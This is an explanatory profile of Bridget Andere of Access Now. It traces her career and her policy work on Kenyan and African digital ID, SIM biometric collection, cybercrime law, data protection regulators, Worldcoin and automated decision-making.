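# Bridget Andere: career and Africa policy work at Access Now

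## Who is Bridget Andere, and what is her role at Access Now?

Bridget Andere is a Kenyan lawyer and a Senior Policy Analyst at Access Now, an international non-profit that works on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to digital technology. According to her Access Now staff profile, *Bridget Andere*, she works on data governance, digital identification, freedom of expression and emerging technologies. Her work covers Kenya more than any other country, and nearly all the rest concerns other parts of Africa.

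Access Now has existed since 2009. *Strengthening Data Protection in Africa* (2024), a report Andere wrote with Megan Kathure, lists the organisation's methods as direct technical support for people at risk, advocacy, grants to grassroots groups, and gatherings such as RightsCon, its conference on human rights and technology. Access Now also coordinates #KeepItOn, the international coalition against internet shutdowns, which are deliberate disruptions of internet access or of particular platforms, usually on a government's orders. In August 2026 the coalition counted more than 370 member organisations from 106 countries.

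Data governance, the broadest of her four subjects, covers all the rules about who may hold data and what they may do with it. Her work on it has mostly concerned data protection law, which governs how organisations collect, use, share and keep information about people. Much of this law is recent in Africa. Cabo Verde passed the continent's first data protection act in 2001, and Andere and Kathure counted 24 acts passed in the ten years before their report. Kenya passed its act in 2019. Its data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the act, is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC).

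Digital identification, or digital ID, is a government identification system that relies on digital records. These often include biometric data, which are body measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints, face images or iris scans. Private companies also collect biometric data. Safaricom, a large Kenyan mobile operator, asked for facial biometrics when it made its subscribers update their SIM card registrations. Kenyan law required only basic details, such as a name, a date of birth, an address and a copy of an identity document, according to *Stop SIM data-syphoning*, a December 2022 Access Now press release that quotes Andere.

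Freedom of expression covers laws about what people may say online. It must also cover internet shutdowns, since eight of the ten newest items on Andere's profile concern them and Access Now does not name them among her subjects. In her published work, "emerging technologies" mainly means automated decision-making systems, which are programs that use data to make or shape decisions about people. Many of these systems are also called AI.

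### What a policy analyst there produces

Bridget Andere is a policy analyst at Access Now. Her job involves more than writing research papers, and her name appears in several capacities.

Some texts name Andere as author, including the 2024 report and *Protecting data protection rights in Kenya*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy. The piece, which lists her as its only contributor, sets out the recommendations of a paper that Access Now had just published on Kenya's data protection law. Its readers were largely practitioners, who could count the article towards their continuing professional education.

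More often she appears in press releases, with two or three sentences of reaction. Jaimee Kokonya, Access Now's Africa Campaigner, usually supplies a second quotation that makes a different point. In the Safaricom release, Kokonya called the company's demands "nothing less than unconscionable", while Andere argued that governments must step in when companies manipulate laws and regulations. When a private citizen petitioned Kenya's parliament to ban TikTok in August 2023, Andere said that any regulation of such platforms must be "lawful, necessary, and proportionate", the standard test in human rights law for limits on free expression. Kokonya warned of overreach and growing authoritarianism. Press officers commonly draft or polish such quotations, so these quotations are good evidence of Andere's public position but weaker evidence of her own writing.

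Other publications are letters written on behalf of the organisation or a coalition. Access Now's *Open letter* (2022) to Safaricom is dated 27 October and opens with a description of Access Now and what it stands for. It was addressed to the company's data protection officer, with two other executives copied. Access Now published the letter on its website on 14 December, the same day as the press release. The letter appears on Andere's profile, which links her to the subject but does not show that she drafted it.

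One email also shows Andere collecting signatures for a coalition letter. On 16 June 2022, she wrote to the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan network for people interested in technology policy. In *Request for sign-ons*, Andere (2022) asked organisations to sign a #KeepItOn letter urging the Kenyan government and internet providers to keep the internet running through the general elections that August. Organisations had until the next day to add their names to a shared document or write to her directly.

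Journalists also interview Andere. In July 2025, Context spoke to her about arrests under Kenya's cybercrime law for *Kenya's Digital Crackdown Having 'Chilling' Effect On Rights*.

Access Now's policy work sometimes involves court cases. In Uganda, it asked to join a case against the national digital ID programme as a friend of the court, which would let it offer legal argument without being a party. Andere and Kathure quote from that filing and call it "our amicus brief", but they do not say who drafted it, and "our" may refer to the organisation.

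### Legal training and earlier work

Andere took a law degree (LLB) at the University of Nairobi and then a postgraduate diploma at the Kenya School of Law. In Kenya, a law degree alone does not qualify someone to practise. Graduates must also complete vocational training, which includes the diploma, and a period of supervised work called pupillage before they can apply for admission as advocates.

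She later became an Advocate of the High Court of Kenya, the ordinary title of a Kenyan lawyer whom the court has admitted. An advocate with a current practising certificate may represent clients in the country's courts and draw up legal documents for a fee. Access Now calls her a "qualified" advocate, which does not make clear whether she still takes cases.

She is also a commissioner for oaths. Kenya's Chief Justice appoints practising advocates as commissioners to take sworn statements. A witness swears to the contents of an affidavit in front of the commissioner, who signs it, and a court can then receive it as evidence.

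Her remaining qualification is in arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute choose a private person to decide it instead of a judge. Andere signed her June 2022 email with the letters MCIArb, so by then she was a Member of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a London-based professional body for arbitrators. Member is the grade above Associate and below Fellow. It shows training or experience in the field, but it is not a licence, since parties can generally appoint anyone they agree on.

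Before joining Access Now, she worked in the private sector, in commercial law and in civil and criminal litigation. She specialised in corporate restructuring, which means reorganising a company's debts, ownership or operations, often when it is in financial trouble. She also worked as a research assistant for doctoral thesis supervision. Access Now doesn't name the employers or university or give dates for these jobs, so it is unclear how long she practised law, or whether she did the research job before, during or after her legal work.

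Nothing in that list is digital-rights work, and no digital-rights work of hers from before Access Now is on record. A colleague makes a useful comparison. Naro Omo-Osagie, the organisation's Africa Policy and Advocacy Manager, had advised technology companies as a lawyer and held a Google policy fellowship in Nigeria before she joined, according to Access Now's *Naro Omo-Osagie*. Andere seems to have come to the field from general practice. (Keith Andere, a Kenyan internet consultant, is a different person, and his work should not count towards hers.)

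### Her job titles since 2020

Access Now gives no starting date for her and no history of her posts. The titles in press releases, an email signature and a report's contact line fill in a good part of it:

- **December 2020.** The oldest item that Access Now lists on her profile is a post of 16 December, a collection of Tanzanians' accounts of a shutdown. A Swahili version followed three days later. No job title for her survives from this time.
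- **October 2021.** In its announcement of the paper on Kenya's data protection law, Access Now quoted her as "Africa Policy Associate". This is the earliest title on record. She still had it on 16 December 2021, in Access Now's *Kenya must bin its repressive Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Bill*, and in a release of 23 February 2022 that survives as a repost, Scoop's *Go Back To The Drawing Board*.
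- **June 2022.** Her email to the KICTANet list gives "Africa Policy Analyst". Access Now used the same title on 1 August, in a warning against blocking online platforms during the Kenyan elections, and again in the Safaricom release of 14 December.
- **August 2023.** The release on the TikTok petition, dated 24 August, is the first to call her "Senior Policy Analyst". The contact line of the January 2024 report has the same words, as does the Context interview of July 2025. It was still her title on a version of the profile whose newest item dates from 5 August 2026.

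She therefore moved from associate to analyst between late February and mid-June 2022, and became a senior analyst between mid-December 2022 and late August 2023. The second change removed the word "Africa" from her title, which then stayed the same for about three years. Her work still seems to focus on Africa, because the newest items on her profile are all about African countries.

The first firm evidence that Andere was on Access Now's staff is the quotation of October 2021. The Tanzanian post suggests that she may well have joined in 2020, because Access Now's *Region* archive for Africa shows her name directly beneath the post's summary, where a byline would be. However, the name could come from the link to her profile, which Access Now could have added later. She could also have worked there for months before her name appeared on anything.

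Access Now's biography of Andere says that she has worked there in various capacities, "including taking on transitional leadership roles", but does not name those roles or say when she held them. The phrase would ordinarily mean standing in for a manager or running a team through a reorganisation, though none of the titles above is a manager's. A senior analyst might cover a post like Omo-Osagie's for a while, but it would be a guess to say that Andere did.

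### How to read the staff profile

Below the biography, Access Now lists many items under her name. They include texts she wrote, texts that quote her, and statements that an organisation or coalition issued in its own name, so the list works more like a tag than a bibliography.

The labels on the items help only a little. Of 44 items from December 2020 to August 2026, 36 are labelled as press releases, six as posts and two as publications. Access Now uses "Press Release" most loosely, applying it to a public petition against a Kenyan digital ID bill, a letter to Kenya's government that begins "We the undersigned organisations", and the August 2026 #KeepItOn appeal to Zambia's president, made on behalf of the coalition's members.

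There are also fewer separate pieces of work than items. Four entries published on 13 August 2024, two in English and two in Spanish, are about a single shutdown on Annobón, an island of Equatorial Guinea. Access Now also often lists a letter and the press release announcing it separately, as it did with the June 2024 letter to the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia about its publication of customers' data and the November 2023 letter about the blocking of Telegram in Kenya.

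Of the two research papers, only the 2024 one is certainly Andere's, because it names her as one of its two authors. It is less clear whether she wrote the 2021 paper on Kenya. The announcement quotes her but does not call her the author, and her IAPP article refers to "our paper", a phrase any member of staff could have used.

It is harder to tell whether Andere wrote *Kenya's sneak attack on privacy*, which Access Now published in January 2021. The post criticizes an amendment that lets a minister demand data from any phone or computer, mainly because the minister may seek a court order but does not have to. Andere and Kathure made the same objection to the amendment three years later, which is consistent with Andere having written the post, but their footnote credits it to Access Now and names no individual. The profile connects Andere with the post, and she probably wrote it, but this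 is unproven.

The list also omits some of her work. It gathers material from Access Now's own website, so it leaves out the IAPP article and the email to KICTANet, two of the clearest examples of her own writing. Access Now also wrote the biography above the list. Her email signature also gives the CIArb membership, and Context, an outside news outlet, gives the same job title. Only the biography supports her degree, her diploma and her years in private practice, which is usual for such details about staff.

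## What has she worked on in Kenya?

The oldest Kenyan item on Andere's profile is the 27 January 2021 post about government access to phones and computers, which she probably wrote. It is about an amendment to the Official Secrets Act that President Uhuru Kenyatta signed on 11 December 2020 as part of the Statute Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act, which changes many statutes at once. The Official Secrets Act previously let a minister demand telegraph records, but its new wording covers anyone who owns or controls equipment that sends or receives data, which means almost anyone with a phone.

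The text that Access Now quoted says the Cabinet Secretary for the interior "may" apply to the High Court for an order when the national interest calls for it. The objection that the minister could skip the court rests on the word "may". A narrower reading is that the minister may choose whether to seek the data but must go through the court to get it. The penalty clause gives Access Now's reading some support, since it applies to failure to comply with a "request" and does not mention an order. The maximum penalty is a fine of one million shillings (then about $9,150), a year in prison, or both.

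Requiring a court order lets a judge, who is outside the government, ask what the data is for and refuse a demand that is too wide before anyone hands over data. Without one, the minister alone decides what the national interest covers, and the owner of the phone must comply or risk prison. Access Now thought this was a practical danger because Kenya's security services already had a record of unlawful surveillance, so it asked parliament to make the court order compulsory. In July 2024, Access Now and other groups were still making the same complaint about the amendment.

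### Digital ID: the Huduma Bill and Maisha Namba

Kenya's national identity card is in practice the only document that proves an adult's citizenship, so a change to the ID system can affect access to nearly everything else. In 2019 the government held a mass registration for a central database and a single identification number, the Huduma Namba. According to *A Model Governance Framework Analysis of Kenya's Maisha Namba* (Galpin, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), the High Court ruled in January 2020 that the rollout needed a proper legal framework first, and in October 2021 it annulled the decision to issue cards and ordered a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's rights before a high-risk use of their data begins.

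The Huduma Bill 2021, which reached parliament that December, was meant to give the system its own law. A Coalition of Civil Society Organizations' *The Huduma Bill (National Assembly Bill No. 57 of 2021)* (2022) called the bill's changes to ID law the largest since before independence. The Standard's *How Huduma Bill ensures protection of data* set out the case for the bill: it would make public services more efficient and give the number a legal basis, while the new data commissioner would handle privacy.

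In February 2022, after two days of talks with MPs and officials, seventeen organisations, including Access Now, asked parliament to withdraw the bill. Access Now's *Public petition* (2022) calls it "a security surveillance bill". The organisations' most concrete objection was that people would need existing documents, such as an identity card, to get the new number, and some groups had long struggled to obtain these documents. They also objected that a senior official, the Principal Secretary, would act as both prosecutor and judge in decisions about who got a number. With a general election less than six months away, they also feared confusion in voter registration.

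The petition lists only organisations. Andere's documented part is a quotation in the 23 February press release, where she said the bill "will not fix the issue of exclusion". In the same release, Access Now praised the effort to reform the ID system, so it objected to the bill rather than to digital ID itself.

Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill before the August 2022 election. President William Ruto's new government then planned a successor, which became Maisha Namba ("life number"). It consists of a card, a lifelong personal number, a central population register, and the e-Citizen portal for government services and payments. The government argued that the system would streamline services and help people gain legal identity. Its lawyers told a court that Maisha Namba was merely an upgrade and "rebranding" of existing documents and involved no new data collection.

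Access Now joined two group statements on the plan in 2023. In May, nine groups accepted that digital services were inevitable and could be convenient, but asked the government to slow down and consult the public, according to Biometric Update's *Activists urge Kenya not to repeat mistakes of Huduma Namba*. Biometric Update's *Kenyan rights groups warn digital ID program repeating past mistakes* reported that by September ten groups were complaining that the government had published no data protection impact assessment and wanted it to abolish the vetting of ID applicants. Neither report mentions Andere.

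Vetting is the extra screening that officials apply to Nubians, Kenyan Somalis and other communities associated with the borders. Because of it, the groups thought a better database could make matters worse. A child whose parents could not get identity cards may be unable to register, and that child loses more as more services come to depend on the number. In 2020 the High Court had dismissed a discrimination claim of this kind, mainly because the law behind Huduma Namba did not create vetting. Galpin and colleagues thought the court had overlooked indirect discrimination. They wrote with guidance from Haki na Sheria, one of the groups behind the petition, so their account is not neutral, but the problem they describe has been well documented for decades.

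A court order had halted the issue of Maisha cards, but it ended in February 2024 and the cards began to circulate. Civil society groups told the researchers that by that spring schools already needed the number to enrol pupils in the national education database. An appeal lodged in the Huduma Namba case in 2020 was still undecided in August 2024. That is the latest firm date available, and the scheme's legal position in 2026 is unclear.

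### SIM cards and Safaricom

Kenya requires mobile operators to record who holds each SIM card. In 2022 the telecoms regulator, the Communications Authority, was pressing subscribers to update their records. Its head, Ezra Chiloba, warned that fraud, kidnapping and terrorism thrive on poor registration, Biometric Update reported. He described the exercise as verifying SIM holders' information, according to CIPIT's *Mandatory SIM Card Registration*. But Safaricom was also collecting images of its customers' faces. Long queues formed at its shops before the April deadline, which the regulator then moved to October.

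Access Now published a post against the practice on 30 June 2022. It appears on Andere's profile but has no named author. Its legal argument, that the 2015 rules required only basic details, is strong because the regulator had at first directed the collection but later corrected itself. The post also opposed draft regulations that would have made such collection lawful, arguing mainly that people cannot replace their faces as they can a password, so a leak does lasting harm. Access Now also dismissed as false the operators' claim that facial images would prevent crime, but with weaker support. It cited the UN human rights chief on identity theft, which has little bearing on kidnapping or terrorism.

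According to the post, subscribers could also ask an operator what data it held on them, demand that it erase anything it had collected unlawfully, and press the ODPC to investigate. Meanwhile, the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-law organisation, had asked the High Court to order Safaricom to delete the images.

The open letter to Safaricom is better evidence of Andere's own involvement, because Access Now published it with her name among the signatories. She signed it with Jaimee Kokonya and Isedua Oribhabor, the organisation's Business and Human Rights Lead. They wanted Safaricom to delete the facial data and tell the customers affected. They also wanted an independent public report on any data protection impact assessment the company had made beforehand. Safaricom's security chief had said the company carried out such an assessment for every new process involving personal information,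 but it had not said publicly whether it had done one here. Safaricom defended the collection as protection against cybercrime.

The signatories asked for an answer by 8 November 2022 and planned to publish the letter on 11 November, but it did not come out until mid-December. Safaricom had already dropped the biometric requirement before the 15 October registration deadline. The letter is dated after that deadline, so it cannot have caused the change. Earlier pressure, including the June post, may have helped, but the regulator's correction is at least as likely a cause.

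Safaricom does not seem to have met the demand for deletion. Access Now's *Halt human rights abuses* (July 2025) still described the company as storing biometric data, without specifying whether this included the images from 2021 and 2022. New SIM regulations from May 2025 define biometric data broadly enough to include DNA and earlobe shape, but do not require operators to collect any of it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). After a public outcry that November, the Communications Authority said it had issued no directive to collect biometrics. Dawan Africa summarised the Authority's stated aim as reducing fraud and identity theft by tying every line to a verified person.

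### Online speech and the cybercrime law

Andere's work on speech in Kenya has repeatedly dealt with the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018. The Act covers fraud, identity theft and data breaches, but it also made it a crime to publish false information or harass people online. A 2021 bill would have added to the Act. That December, Access Now objected to the bill's vague new offences for online conduct that might lead people into self-harm or cult-like activity, its ban on even possessing pornography, and its prison terms of up to 25 years. In Access Now's statement, Andere said the bill would create "an oppressive system of government-domination of Kenya's online spaces".

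Access Now and five other organisations had already sent parliament a memorandum on the bill that July. By December lawmakers had removed a clause that would have widened the offence of cyberterrorism, and Access Now welcomed the change. It wanted them to pause work on the bill until the Court of Appeal had ruled on a challenge to the 2018 Act by the Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE). The 2021 bill does not seem to have become law, but parts of it came back four years later.

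After his election in 2022, Ruto said that Kenyans no longer needed end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message, because his government would not spy on them. In *What encryption is, and why Kenyans should keep using it*, Access Now welcomed the promise but advised people to keep encrypting. The post, dated 21 October, is on Andere's profile and has no named author. In it, Access Now argues against "back doors", which give the police special access to encrypted messages, because they weaken the system for everyone and criminals could move to services hosted abroad. The post is less convincing on child abuse. Encryption does protect children's data, as the post says, but that leaves open how investigators could find abusive images in messages they cannot read.

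Ruto's promises came up again in July 2024, after mass protests against that year's Finance Bill, which would have raised taxes. He had withdrawn the bill on 26 June. In Access Now's *Open letter to Kenya's government*, 28 organisations accused the authorities of abducting online activists and forcing detainees to unlock their phones, and called for investigations and the release of people held arbitrarily. Kenya's national human rights commission had counted 39 deaths and 627 arrests. Ruto maintained that the arrests were lawful.

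The signatories also thought it highly likely that the internet disruption on 25 June, at the height of the protests, was deliberate. Safaricom and Airtel blamed damage to undersea cables. The timing is suspicious, but the disruption also reached Uganda and Burundi, and a cable fault would explain that just as well. The signatories' request for an independent inquiry was easier to defend than their conclusion.

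Again, the letter lists only organisations. Andere said in Access Now's accompanying release, *Kenyan authorities must respect the constitution and stop cracking down*, that human rights "do not come with an opt-out clause during times of crisis".

She gave the fullest statement of her views on the subject in an interview with Context a year later, after the blogger Albert Ojwang died in custody. Police had arrested him over posts about a senior officer. She described a "chilling effect" in which people who expect punishment for speaking stop speaking, even if nobody ever charges them. In 2021 she had wanted parliament to work with civil society on better amendments to the cybercrime law, but by the time of the interview she wanted the whole Act repealed. Context reported that the government defended the Act as a way to curb online scams, child pornography and cyberstalking. Repeal would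 remove those offences too, and in the published interview, which Context edited for length, she does not say what should replace them.

She also credited public pressure with changing two finance bills. She said loosely that the 2024 bill was "struck down", but Ruto withdrew it himself, with no court involved. He did so a day after the protests peaked, which strongly supports her larger point. Her evidence is weaker for the 2025 bill, which lost a clause giving the tax authority access to taxpayers' personal and financial data, because she does not show that protest was the reason.

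Ruto signed Parliament's cybercrime amendments on 15 October 2025. They let a state committee order websites and apps blocked, and widened the offence of cyber harassment, which carries up to ten years in prison. Human Rights Watch's *Kenya* (2025) called for the repeal of the vaguest parts but noted that the final text was better than the first draft. The High Court soon suspended the most disputed provisions.

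The courts have since struck down parts of the Act. On 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal decided the BAKE case that Access Now had wanted parliament to wait for. It struck down the two false-information offences, comparing them to "unguided missiles", but upheld the rest, including cyber harassment and the state's surveillance powers, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026). On 2 July the High Court struck down two of the 2025 amendments. One gave the state the power to block websites, and the judge rejected the state's argument that the law implied court oversight, according to Gichigi's *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act* (2026). The other made it a crime to send a message "likely" to drive someone to suicide, an offence she found too vague, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court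 Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026).

This is well short of the repeal that Andere asked for, and both sides have gone to the Supreme Court over the March ruling. Njaaga (2026) reported in *Rights groups move to Supreme Court over cyber law surveillance powers* that BAKE and three other groups want the court to strike down the harassment offence and the surveillance powers. The public prosecutor has appealed to restore the false-information offences, arguing that their loss leaves a legal vacuum. The Speaker of the National Assembly makes the same argument, and on 17 July the Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal late (*The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya*, 2026). For now prosecutors cannot use those two offences, but journalists can still face charges under other parts of the law, as Ngugi (2026) pointed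 out in September in *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA's Reach Against Journalists*.

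## What has she argued about data protection and automated decisions?

Andere first addressed Kenya's data protection law as a whole in October 2021. On the 27th, Access Now published *Data protection in Kenya: how is this right protected?*, a paper on the Data Protection Act of 2019. She promoted the paper but may not have written it.

Two weeks earlier, the High Court had ruled in the Huduma Namba case that the Act applied retrospectively to data the government had gathered for the ID system, according to ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. In her IAPP article, Andere cited the litigation as evidence that Kenyans needed the Act. She called its provisions "progressive and well-thought-out" but said the ODPC lacked proper independence.

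In the paper, Access Now therefore asked the government to end the seemingly compulsory involvement of the ICT minister and the security services in the ODPC's work, and to fund the office adequately. It also asked for clearer limits on the national security and public interest exemptions, and for Kenya to ratify two data protection treaties, including the African Union's Malabo Convention. It asked the ODPC to give the public more than 14 days to comment on draft rules, and to require less paperwork from people who complain and from organisations that register.

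Privacy International's *Analysis of Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019* had already called for a well-resourced ODPC that could work independently of the government. The concern was reasonable because the Act gives the minister the power to make regulations. The ODPC drafted the detailed rules, but *The Data Protection General Regulations 2021* names the Cabinet Secretary as the person who made them.

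### The 2024 report and its case against exemptions

In *Strengthening Data Protection in Africa*, Andere and Kathure examined the same problems across the continent. The 17-page report analyzes law and policy, with case studies from Kenya, Uganda, Ghana and South Africa. Andere and Kathure chose the cases to illustrate their points, so they are weak evidence of how common each problem is.

Andere and Kathure counted 35 data protection laws, 24 of them from the ten years before their report, but the IAPP wrote that all 35 dated from that decade. The mistake probably started with Access Now's post announcing the report, *How governments can strengthen data protection in Africa*, which puts 35 laws in the past decade but then says that the first dates from 2001. By May 2024, 37 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws, according to *The State of Data Protection Legislation in Africa*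 (Mureithi, 2024), and the number is probably higher now.

The report's first argument is that the exemptions in these laws are so broad that governments can take back the protection they have given. Part VII of Kenya's Act has exemptions for purposes including national security, court orders, journalism and research. Section 8 also makes working with the security services one of the commissioner's functions.

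Andere and Kathure concede that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which influenced many African laws, has similar exemptions. The difference, in their view, is that the GDPR attaches conditions. Article 23 requires a law that restricts people's data rights to specify details such as the purpose and the kinds of data involved. Article 89 requires safeguards for data used in research or statistics, such as replacing names with codes. If a law just says "national security", a court has little basis for judging any particular use of data.

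Andere made the same point at a 2024 web forum about the report, saying that most exemptions in the region concern security and are "not very specific" about when they apply or to whom.

The argument is sound, but the case studies fit it loosely. The 2020 amendment on access to phones and computers changed the Official Secrets Act, so it bypasses the Data Protection Act rather than using one of its exemptions. The authors also describe a Ugandan government plan to track every vehicle in real time and the reported purchase of 5,552 Huawei surveillance cameras. The government justified both on security grounds, but the authors do not show that it relied on an exemption in the data protection law. Their best example is a draft Kenyan revenue strategy (they call it a debt strategy), which proposed exempting the tax authority, an agency almost everyone has to deal with, from the Data Protection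 Act altogether.

Ghana is a newer example. Its 2012 act requires a minister's certificate before anyone can use the national security exemption, but a bill introduced in October 2025 would drop that requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*.

### Privacy and Uganda's digital ID

The second argument is that a data protection law cannot replace the right to privacy. Andere and Kathure give data protection law the fairly narrow job of reducing the risks of collecting and processing data and offsetting the imbalance of power between the organisations that hold data and the people it describes. Privacy also covers a person's body, home and property. A government could therefore store fingerprints securely, follow every data protection rule, and still violate privacy because it should not have taken the fingerprints.

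They apply this to Ndaga Muntu, Uganda's digital ID programme. The government relied on its data protection law to defend the programme as legal. Two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness, challenged the programme in the High Court. Access Now applied to be a friend of the court in 2023, together with ARTICLE 19 and CIPESA, an African technology-policy group.

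The argument is that taking biometric data without consent can amount to searching a person, as courts have found, which brings in the right to privacy. Consent at enrolment, which the government could cite in response, is hardly free because anyone who refuses loses access to welfare and health services. A data protection law does not change that.

Andere and Kathure support the first step with *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius* (2015), in which the court agreed that compulsory fingerprinting interferes with privacy. But the court allowed the interference as a proportionate way to prevent identity fraud, a point they mention only in a footnote. Opponents of an ID scheme must therefore show that its harm outweighs its benefit, as well as that it affects privacy. Here, the loss of welfare and health care seems a stronger argument than the fingerprinting itself.

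### Can the regulators act independently?

Andere and Kathure argue that most African data protection authorities are not independent in practice, mainly because ministries or other agencies control their budgets. Kenya's ODPC gets its money through the ICT ministry, and Uganda's authority depends on the National Information Technology Authority. A regulator in this position may have to investigate the body that funds it, or another agency under the same minister.

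They credit the ODPC with penalising private companies. It fined Whitepath and Regus for unlawful processing and Oppo Kenya for using someone's photograph without consent. They find it much weaker where a public body is involved. The ODPC stayed silent about the facial images that telecoms companies collected during SIM registration, and the regulator behind that exercise answers to the same ministry as the ODPC.

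The ODPC was also lenient in 2021, when many Kenyans found that political parties had registered them as members without their knowledge. It worked with the Registrar of Political Parties on a website where people could resign from these parties. The authors thought the ODPC should have investigated and identified the culprits, as the Act allows. In Ghana, they criticised the data protection commission for saying nothing about alleged data breaches and fraud connected to the national ID card.

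The pattern is suggestive, but the authors have no direct evidence that a ministry told a regulator to hold back. A shortage of staff or caution could have had the same result. The budget explanation also fits the political party case poorly, since the Registrar is not part of the ICT ministry.

At the web forum, Grace Mutung'u, an independent researcher, was less critical of the regulators than Andere. She said that they "try to be as independent as possible from the executive" and had done "pretty well" at implementing the law. She agreed with Andere on some points, naming exemptions as the main worry among privacy professionals she had met and saying that enforcement generally falls short of what the laws promise. But Andere wants to change the structure of the regulators, while Mutung'u gave more weight to what their staff achieve within it. For example, Mutung'u praised Nigeria's commission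 because it can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint.

Kenya has since begun discussing amendments to its Act. Proposals include a board to which the ODPC would report, more discretion over fines, and a tribunal to hear appeals against the ODPC's decisions. A board would make the ODPC more independent only if the ministry did not control the board's members, and the Future of Privacy Forum's account does not specify who would appoint them.

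### Worldcoin in court

The report's main example of a company defying a weak regulator is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb. In Kenya it offered each person tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. Andere and Kathure call the company behind Worldcoin "Tech for Humanity", but its name is Tools for Humanity.

According to Andere and Kathure, the ODPC ordered the company to stop collecting data, but it continued. The company had written to ask the ODPC to lift the restrictions and said it would treat silence as agreement. The government suspended the project on 2 August 2023. They concluded that companies are unlikely to behave like this where they expect serious legal consequences.

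The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) confirms the defiance. In its judgment of 5 May 2025, the court found that the company had told the ODPC it would go on processing data despite a directive to restrict it. It also found a good deal that the report leaves out:

- The Worldcoin companies and their Kenyan agent started collecting biometric data without valid registration.
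- They did not carry out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires. The companies said that they had submitted one.
- The consent was invalid. The tokens put pressure on poor people to agree, the information was vague, and the agent's staff often accepted the terms on users' behalf.
- They sent the data abroad without showing that it would be adequately protected there.

The court gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the ODPC's supervision, and banned further collection on the same terms.

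The judgment gives less support to the idea that Kenya's law itself was too weak. The court relied on the same Act that was in force when the company ignored the ODPC. The ODPC had also cancelled the company's registration certificates on 5 September 2023, four months before Andere and Kathure published, which they do not mention. However, the order to destroy the data came 21 months after the suspension, and the five civil society organisations that brought the case had to go to court because the Act allows only people whose data is at issue to complain to the ODPC. The delay and the need to go to court support the report's wider concern about slow and patchy enforcement more than its claim about how the company saw the law.

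In *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026) concluded that political, legal and regulatory resistance eventually closed the project. They count it among a growing number of cases in which local agencies have used existing laws to assert control over new technology. In November 2026, Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing head of the ODPC, gave another reason for Kenya's difficulties. The country depends on foreign technology and has limited technical expertise, which weakens it in negotiations with global firms, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). A larger budget for the ODPC would solve only part of this problem.

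### Automated decisions and the housing programme

The longest part of the report is about whether data protection law can be used to hold automated decision-making systems (ADMs) to account. People often do not know that such a system has affected them. Public bodies rarely announce that they use one, and developers refuse to explain how it works to protect trade secrets. Data protection law offers a way to scrutinize these systems because they use personal data.

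Kenya's Act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or otherwise significantly affects them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person consents.

The 2021 regulations also require an organisation to tell people that it is making fully automated decisions, explain the logic in a meaningful way, prevent discriminatory effects, and let people give their side and have a human intervene. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment.

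Andere and Kathure test these rules on Kenya's Affordable Housing Programme. The government's guidelines described a system that would give applicants a credit score and decide on their applications automatically. It would draw on:

- metadata from the applicant's phone or other device
- social media and email data
- psychometric profiles, which try to measure personality or attitudes
- records from telecoms, utility companies and credit bureaus
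- data about small businesses

The authors rely on the guidelines, so their example shows what the government planned and not how the system treated any real applicant.

A decision about someone's home affects them significantly, so the right applies. The government would have to tell applicants what data it wanted and why, explain how the score worked, assess the risks beforehand and offer human review. But the exceptions are broad, and the government could argue that scoring is necessary for a housing contract or that applicants consented when they applied. Andere and Kathure do not examine these arguments, though their objection to consent in Uganda would apply equally to someone who must hand over their emails to be considered for a house.

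They focus on another loophole, which exempts an organisation from notifying people when this is "not practicable". The organisation has a strong incentive to decide that notifying them isn't practicable.

They also doubt the safeguards that remain. An impact assessment may be superficial because the organisation that wants to use the system is responsible for it, and it is unclear who would stop a system whose risks nobody could reduce. They want assessments before and after the system goes into use, covering all human rights and not just privacy. Human review is prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when it is wrong. An official with hundreds of housing applications may simply follow the score. The right covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, so even a quick human check could give an organisation grounds to say the right does not apply.

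South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act contains a similar right, limited to decisions based on a profile of, for example, a person's creditworthiness, health or conduct. An organisation that relies on the contract exception must either have granted the person's request or let them challenge the decision and give them enough information about the system's logic to do so. Andere and Kathure prefer Kenya's rules because they explicitly require organisations to eliminate bias and assess high-risk systems. However, the South African law, as their report describes it, is stricter in one respect, because it has exceptions for contracts and for laws or codes of conduct but none for consent.

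### What the report recommends

Andere and Kathure end with five recommendations:

1. More African governments should ratify the Malabo Convention, which 15 states had done by then.
2. Governments should free data protection authorities from the control of other agencies and officials, and guarantee their funding.
3. Lawmakers should make exemptions specific.
4. Governments should set up public registers that show where and how ADMs are in use.
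5. Governments should be cautious about investing in ADMs, so as not to deepen social and economic problems.

The registers are the most practical idea, because people cannot contest a decision or demand an explanation unless they know a system exists. The report does not specify who would run the registers or what would happen to agencies that left systems out. Ratification looks harder. Mutung'u told the forum that governments worried the convention's civil liberties protections could weaken their security services, and the African Union now plans to revise the text. None of the five recommendations covers keeping privacy law separate from data protection law, although that was one of the report's four main arguments.

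### Her views on AI

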